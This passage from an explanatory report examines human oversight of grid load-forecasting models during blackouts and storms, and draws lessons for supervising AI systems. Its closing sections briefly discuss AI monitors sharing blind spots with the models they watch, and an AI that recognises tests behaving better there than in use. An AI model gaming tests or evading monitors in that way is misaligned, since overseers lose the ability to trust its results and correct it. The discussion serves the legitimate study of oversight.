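Bad advice hurt the dermatology professionals less, but good advice also helped them less. Expertise may have made them rely less on the AI without making them much better at telling when it was right. The tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of expertise. Within the art experiment, though, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

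In a logical-reasoning experiment with 249 people, a tutorial helped participants who had misjudged their own performance judge it more accurately, but it had almost no effect on how often they answered correctly when the AI was wrong.

These results support the earlier finding that people often follow wrong advice, and that improving their understanding or confidence may not stop them. They are weaker evidence about distribution shift, because the five experiments varied whether the AI's advice was correct, not whether a case resembled the AI's training data. Participants therefore had little reason to expect the case itself to cause problems.

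### Which manual adjustments help

Companies that sell goods also use software to forecast demand, and their planners often adjust the forecasts by hand. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies and found that planners made too many adjustments. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which the paper attributes to optimism.

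The pattern during Elliott was the opposite of the one in the company research. PJM improved its forecast for 23 December by adjusting it upward and worsened its forecast for the 24th by adjusting it downward. The two utilities that used adders had the smallest errors for the 24th. Both findings can hold because people raise forecasts for different reasons. A sales planner may be hopeful, while a grid operator usually fears running short. The companies' data also cover thousands of ordinary decisions, whereas Elliott was one storm in which almost every model's forecast was too low.

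A little arithmetic shows why the same adjustment can help on one day and hurt on another. Let *e* be the actual load minus the model's forecast, and *a* the amount the operator adds. The remaining error is *e − a*, so when the model is too low, the adjustment helps only if

0 < *a* < 2*e*

An operator's adjustment improves a forecast only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the model's error. Adding five percent therefore helps only when load turns out more than 2.5 percent above the model's forecast. PJM's average peak forecast error in January 2026 was 1.87 percent, and adding five percent to a forecast with an error of that size would make it less accurate.

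PJM's preliminary forecast for 23 December 2022 was about 11,400 MW too low, so any increase of less than 22,800 MW would have improved it. For the 24th, staff lowered a forecast that was already too low, so any reduction would have made it less accurate. Operators therefore need good reasons for raising or lowering a forecast before they work out the exact amount.

In laboratory experiments, people tend to adjust a model's predictions too little on outliers. What PJM did for the 23rd fits this pattern, as do the cautious but inadequate precautions that Duke and LG&E/KU took. The similarity doesn't show that the cause was the same, because a volunteer who makes a large adjustment doesn't have to pay for 10,000 MW of extra generating capacity.

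### Volunteers and trained crews

Most of what researchers know about reliance on AI comes from people with no special training in the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used lay people or online workers. The setting can also be very different from a control room. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 U.S. participants earned £2.25 plus a bonus of up to £3 for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images.

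Trained crews should do better than the workers who judged defendants, because they know their grid, work in teams and answer for their mistakes. ERCOT's forecasters, for example, caught their software's holiday error. The workers were right only about 60 percent of the time on familiar cases, when guessing would have given 50, so they had little basis for overruling a model.

Experience could also make crews worse supervisors in one way, by giving them longer to learn to trust the model. The chess players made 20 decisions with their adviser, but a grid forecaster may have worked for years with a model that is rarely off by more than three percent. Crews also have less time to think than the chess players did and more to attend to, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under those conditions.

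The experiments cover only part of what went wrong on the grids. They test whether people notice that a model is wrong and how much they correct it. A volunteer who notices an error can always change the answer, but TVA's operators could see their plants failing and had no idle plants left to start.

The sizes of the laboratory effects probably don't carry over to control rooms. The direction of some effects is more likely to, especially the tendency to correct the model's forecasts too little in unusual cases, because the inquiries found something similar among professionals with far more at stake.

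### Rehearsing events that nobody has seen

Bainbridge thought operators who rarely take control should practise on simulators, and that the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training because people so seldom have to intervene. A simple simulator can teach how a process normally behaves. Fast, accurate reactions require frequent practice on a realistic one, and operators who must recognise a fault from changes over time need a simulator that reproduces those changes.

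Drills could plausibly have helped operators and utilities in Texas manage the huge power cuts of 2021, but South Australia's operators had only seven seconds before the interconnector opened, which was too little time for drills to have helped. For failures that fast, Bainbridge recommended reliable automatic protection. She argued that if engineers could not provide it and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

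Simulators have a more basic limit in unprecedented conditions, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system would respond to it. A simulator built from AEMO's models in 2016 would have shown South Australia's wind farms running through every voltage dip, and crews would have learned to rely on the wind farms.

Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general problem-solving strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not, because learning to recognise familiar faults does not prepare people well enough for unknown ones. Following written procedures is not enough either, because operators have to fill the gaps in them. This argument is sensible, but it rests on what psychologists knew about skill and memory, not on a trial comparing trained crews with untrained ones.

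The grid inquiries contain only limited evidence about how well drills work. PJM held a cold-weather drill a week before Winter Storm Elliott and got through the storm without cutting off customers, but it still expected far more of its plants to run than did. An exercise based on Elliott would now let operators practice on a case PJM's operators didn't have, in which a surplus of 31,000 MW disappeared in a day. It could also lead them to expect the next storm to look like Elliott.

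## What the grid inquiries imply for overseeing AI

Operators who have rehearsed for a storm like Elliott still need protection against storms they haven't rehearsed for. The grid crises offer evidence about four kinds of protection: alarms for unfamiliar inputs, ranges around forecasts, precautions that start when agreed conditions are met, and fallbacks that work without the model. People who oversee AI can use all four, although general AI systems differ from load models in ways that make some of them less effective.

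### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

The simplest novelty alarm warns people when any input falls outside its range in the training data. During Elliott it would have flagged the night that was three standard deviations colder than one operator's December norm. The alarm also has to stay quiet on ordinary days. If a model has 100 unrelated inputs and each leaves its range on one day in 1,000, the alarm would go off on about 35 days a year, and staff would probably learn to ignore it.

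Checking inputs one at a time misses new combinations, so a better alarm measures how unusual the inputs are together. For two inputs, let *x* and *y* be the number of standard deviations each lies from its average, and ρ the correlation between them. A standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is

distance = √((*x*² − 2ρ*xy* + *y*²) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

In an invented city, winter days average 35°F (2°C) with a standard deviation of 12 degrees Fahrenheit, and the correlation between one day's temperature and the next is 0.8. A 5°F (−15°C) day that follows another 5°F day has a distance of 2.6. The same 5°F day after a 45°F (7°C) day has a distance of 5.3, because temperatures there rarely fall so far overnight. An alarm set at 4 would go off only in the second case, the kind of sudden drop that caused errors in load models during Elliott.

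This alarm needs a good estimate of how the inputs normally vary together. Fifty inputs form 1,225 pairs, and a few winters of data provide little information about the rarer combinations.

An alarm cannot monitor an input that nobody recorded, such as the number of voltage dips in South Australia. An input alarm also misses faults in the model itself. ERCOT's forecasters caught their software's holiday error by looking at its output, which suggests checking both inputs and outputs.

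Even a correct alarm does not tell operators how many megawatts to add.

A language model's training range is hard to define. Nearly every long request is a sequence of words the model has never processed, but most are harmless variations on familiar requests. A useful alarm would have to measure how new the task is, and developers have no short list of inputs to check, like the one for a load model.

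### Ranges around a forecast

A forecast range at least gives operators a number of megawatts to prepare for. Conformal prediction is a way to build such a range around any model's forecasts, including those of a neural network whose workings nobody understands. Forecasters take *n* past cases that they did not use to fit the model, measure the error in each and sort the errors by size. If they want the range to contain the true value with probability 1 − α, they pick the error in position

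*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and extend the range by that amount on each side of the new forecast. With 99 past errors and a target of 90 percent, *k* is 90, so they use the 90th smallest error.

If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor. But the argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. A day of record cold breaks this assumption because it is not a random draw from the same pool as the ordinary days before it.

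PJM's forecasts in December 2022 show how a range based on past errors can fail. PJM missed its three percent error target once between 1 and 23 December. If that miss was on the 23rd, its errors on the previous 22 days were all within three percent. A range as wide as the largest of those errors should contain the next peak with a probability of 22/23, or about 96 percent. Around the day-ahead forecast of 126,968 MW, that range would have reached no higher than about 130,900 MW, but load peaked at 136,010 MW.

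The stated coverage is also an average over all days. A 95 percent range can miss on 18 days a year and still achieve that coverage, even if those are the 18 coldest days.

Statisticians have developed versions for changing conditions. One gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, which helps only if there are some. Another widens the range after each miss:

new α = old α + step × (target miss rate − *m*)

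Here *m* is 1 if the last range missed and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10 percent and a step of 0.05, α falls from 0.10 to 0.055 after one miss and to 0.01 after two. With the same 99 past errors, the range extends to the 90th smallest error at first, to the 95th after one miss, and to the largest after two. After a third miss, α is negative and the method gives an infinite range. Such a range cannot miss, but it doesn't help anyone decide how many plants to start, and by the third peak a two-day freeze may be nearly over.

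### How much a costly shortage justifies

Operators still have to choose a point within the range, and the costs of being wrong in each direction can guide them. Suppose each megawatt of shortage costs 20 times as much as each megawatt of surplus. Let *p* be the probability that load will stay within the capacity the operator has prepared. One more megawatt saves 20 units if load goes higher and wastes 1 unit if it doesn't, so adding it pays as long as

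20 × (1 − *p*) > *p*

The two sides are equal when *p* = 20/21, or 95.2 percent. The operator should therefore plan for the 20/21 quantile, the level that load has a 95.2 percent chance of staying below.

The rule is sound, but the operator has to estimate the quantile from past errors. Suppose errors on ordinary days follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percent of the forecast. Suppose load in a severe storm averages 7 percent above the forecast, with the same spread. Several large operators had day-ahead errors of about that size during Elliott.

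| Cost of a shortage relative to a surplus | Quantile | Margin calculated from ordinary days | Chance of a shortage in a severe storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 83.3% | 1.9% | 99% |
| 20 times | 95.2% | 3.3% | 97% |
| 200 times | 99.5% | 5.2% | 82% |

An operator who set the margin to keep shortages to fewer than one day in 20 would still have one in almost every severe storm. Making shortages ten times as costly in the calculation adds less than two percentage points to the margin. It also makes the margin harder to estimate, since three winters contain about 270 days and the 99.5th percentile depends on the worst one or two.

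If severe storms make up one day in 100, adding them to the data raises the margin only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent. The operator has to estimate the quantile for storm days separately. In this example it is 10.3 percent, but real operators have few storms to calculate it from. MISO had the same difficulty with its reserve model during Fern.

The rule also treats every megawatt of shortage as equally harmful. A small shortage might only require demand response, while cuts of 20,000 MW in freezing weather kill people. If the harm per megawatt rises with the size of the shortage, operators should prepare for more than the rule suggests.

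Similar arithmetic can help people decide which of an AI system's decisions to review. If an uncaught error costs 20 times as much as a review, and reviewers always catch errors, any decision with more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong is worth reviewing. But people would have to estimate that chance from past decisions, so the estimate would be least reliable for the unfamiliar cases that most need a review.

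### Acting before anyone proves the model wrong

Operators can rely less on such estimates by agreeing in advance that certain conditions will trigger certain precautions, whatever the model predicts. For example, a forecast temperature below a set level could require them to call plants back from maintenance. Without a trigger, whoever doubts the model has to make the case for precautions. On 20 December 2022, anyone at PJM who wanted to spend heavily on precautions would have had to argue that a surplus of about 31,000 MW might disappear.

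A trigger has to leave enough time to act. PJM's plants under maintenance needed three days. Weather forecasts are less accurate that far ahead, so some precautions will turn out to be unnecessary.

It also needs to lead to a useful action, whereas PJM's cold weather alerts required little of plant owners. Staff must also be able to check whether the condition is met. AEMO's staff could not do this in 2016 because its high-wind procedure depended on design speeds that AEMO had no record of.

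PJM's precautions before Fern are better evidence for acting early, since fewer of its plants failed than during Elliott. They are weaker evidence for using a fixed trigger, because staff may have relied on judgment instead.

A rough calculation suggests when such spending makes sense. PJM paid plants an extra $805 million over ten days. If precautions at that price could prevent a crisis costing $80 billion, the low estimate for Texas in 2021, they would pay for themselves whenever the chance of such a crisis was above about 1 percent. If they could prevent only a tenth of the damage, the chance would have to be above about 10 percent. Reasonable people could disagree about which figure is closer, and it is better to debate this before a storm than during one.

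After a few false alarms, the people paying will press for a higher threshold, as Monongahela Power's complaint about PJM's scheduling suggests. Operators also need agreed conditions for standing down. ERCOT cancelled its reserve warning in February 2021 just as plant failures began to climb.

Companies could set similar triggers for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as changing files or sending messages. An agent might need approval to act when it receives a new type of task, when the developer has just updated the model, or when a second system disagrees with it. People can check these conditions without showing that the agent has made a mistake. But they still have to think of the right conditions, and nobody in 2016 would have written a trigger for the third voltage dip.

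### Fallbacks with different weaknesses

Load shedding can protect a grid even when nobody understands why supply has fallen short. Relays disconnect customers when frequency drops too low, so a bad load forecast, frozen plants and a missing gas supply all produce the same response. Load shedding is a good model for a fallback because it does not use the forecast that may have caused the shortfall. It can still fail, as it did in South Australia, where frequency fell too fast for the relays to save the grid.

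A second forecasting model is usually a weaker fallback, because it often learns from the same data, as PJM's blended forecasts did. ERCOT's backup forecasts worked better in December 2022 because they did not share the holiday error. They were less sophisticated than ERCOT's own models, so an overseer who chose backups by average accuracy might have rejected them.

Fallbacks can also lose their independence during operation, as they did in Texas in 2021, when utilities made manual cuts on circuits reserved for automatic load shedding. Overseers therefore have to check what else depends on a fallback and whether people will be tempted to use it up early.

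An AI system that monitors another may share its blind spots if both come from the same base model or learned from similar data. Both could then fail from a common cause, as grid reserves did. Using a different developer's model may reduce the overlap, but some may remain. Spending limits, delays before irreversible actions and restricted permissions are cruder, but they do not depend on a person or machine recognising the error.

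Crude limits also block useful actions, and a company may loosen them after a long period without trouble. If a fallback depends on people taking over, they need to practise doing so, as Bainbridge argued.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the Act's text as amended to July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. Overseers must be able to:

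- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt

Some of these duties would address weaknesses in the grid cases. The counter in South Australia's turbines was ordinary control software, but a duty to explain a system's limits might have brought it to AEMO's attention. Other duties seem less useful. Operators can be aware of automation bias and still be swayed by it. There is also no obvious way to halt a forecast model safely, because operators still have to decide which plants to run after they switch it off. The authority to override a forecast could not have given TVA's operators more power stations during Elliott.

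These duties do not apply yet. The start date for the group of high-risk uses that includes electricity supply has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

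Most AI for forecasting electricity demand would not be subject to the duties anyway. The Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this as AI that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks of physical harm to people or property. They exclude systems that only inform people or improve efficiency, and limit the category to systems for companies that a member state has formally identified as critical.

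The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies this interpretation to electricity.

| AI system | Draft classification | Reason or purpose given |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data | High-risk | Supports decisions on critical functions such as grid stability and shutdowns |
| Detects anomalies for an operator to check | Not high-risk | Only adds to the operator's information |
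| Warns the control room of a coming outage | Not high-risk | One precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage |
| Forecasts energy demand | Not high-risk | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | Not high-risk | No direct link to harm |

A grid company would probably struggle to tell the first two apart, since both give information to people who then make the decisions. The Commission's reasoning on outage warnings covers false alarms but not missed warnings, although missed warnings caused most of the damage in the grid crises. The Commission also accepts that a malfunction in imbalance forecasting could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but finds no direct link to harm.

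There is a reasonable case for defining high-risk AI narrowly. Grid companies already have legal duties to keep the power on, and treating every forecasting tool as high-risk could discourage them from replacing poor models with better ones. Demand forecasts also cause harm only through the decisions people make with them.

But the emphasis on physical integrity doesn't fit blackouts well. Operators in Texas protected the grid's equipment by cutting off customers, and people died because they had no heating. The guidelines also say companies should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, but not whether the same event could disable both the backup and the AI. PJM had plenty of backups on paper before Elliott, but many were unavailable during the storm.

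In North America, by contrast, many of NERC's standards specify the results that grid companies must achieve, whatever software they use. PJM, for example, had 15 minutes to recover from losing a large unit. This approach avoids arguments about what counts as a safety component, but it gives less protection against a hidden fault that has not yet caused trouble.

The question will matter more as software moves from forecasting to advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision-support systems that could give operators real-time recommendations to help them decide faster in critical moments. In those moments, models are also most likely to face conditions their data doesn't cover, and operators have the least time to check the recommendations.

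### When human oversight becomes an excuse

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies can do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable, since an agency can defend a poor system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

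The Commission's examples give this argument some support. A supervised forecast of grid imbalances falls outside the high-risk category, and so does an anomaly detector whose warnings an operator checks. The Commission excludes these systems because they lack a direct safety function, not because of the supervisor's skill. Still, the operator's role helps to exclude them, and the duty to ensure that the operator can supervise effectively then no longer applies.

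One reply to Green is that Article 14 treats human oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so it does not rely on people alone. This reply works if those requirements are strict and regulators enforce them, but most of the standards that would give them detail are still unfinished.

Human checks can also be useful. ERCOT's forecasters rejected a faulty forecast, and its control room made good decisions under great pressure in 2021. Green's objection applies less to them than to a policy that assumes anyone with an override button will perform as well.

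Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and give evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both for public review before adopting the algorithm. This is better than only checking that a person is present. Such a review would have helped in South Australia if a reviewer had asked manufacturers how their turbines handled repeated voltage dips. But reviewers can also rely on the same past conditions as the model. Before Winter Storm Elliott, PJM could have shown them accurate forecasts, completed checklists and a reassuring winter study. They would have had to ask for a test outside ordinary conditions to learn more.

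### Where general AI differs from a load model

People decide what to do with a load model's forecast, but an AI agent can act on its own output, so a mistake may take effect before anyone sees it. South Australia's wind turbines are a closer comparison to AI agents than PJM's forecasts are. The turbines' software acted within seconds, followed its settings correctly and did the same thing at eight wind farms. Companies run many copies of a single AI model, so one fault could also appear in many places at once.

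Grid operators also get faster feedback than many users of AI. Falling frequency reveals a shortage within seconds, and forecasters know by the end of the day how far off they were, while a subtle fault in a program or a piece of legal advice can stay hidden for months. Load has one true value, which meters can measure except when operators are cutting customers off, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an AI system's summary of a dispute is fair. Without an agreed measure of error, nobody can calculate a conformal range or run a backcast.

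All of this makes general AI harder to oversee than a load forecast, but AI is easier to test. Developers can run a model through millions of test cases, whereas grid operators can't create a freeze to test a forecast, though the value of the AI testing depends on what the tests measure.

A model's headline score can hide unreliable performance, much as an average forecast error can. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Some of this drop may be compounding, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get five independent answers all right only 86 percent of the time. The exam was also built from questions that some model had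 already got wrong, so it does not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Still, the single-try score is a poor guide for a user who needs the right answer every time.

An AI model's test score can also improve without its behaviour changing elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Training the model on cases like those in a test of its conduct improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better, and cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. The cyclone experiment was loosely similar, in that strong cyclones from another ocean helped a weather model but equally deep winter storms did not. In both, examples helped when they resembled the new cases in something more basic than appearance.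 This is a reason for overseers to keep some audits that look nothing like the training material.

Weather does not adapt to the people preparing for it, but people who want to misuse an AI system can search for the cases its safeguards miss. A capable AI system that recognised a test could also behave better in the test than in use, which would make the results a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

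The ability to recognise a test could also make general AI safer. Unlike a load model, a general AI system can read a weather warning, notice that its data come from milder years and ask a person to check. Overseers could take precautions when it asks, but they should be more careful about drawing conclusions when it doesn't, because it also learned what counts as unusual from its training. AEMO had the same problem in 2016, when it took ElectraNet's silence as a sign of safety.
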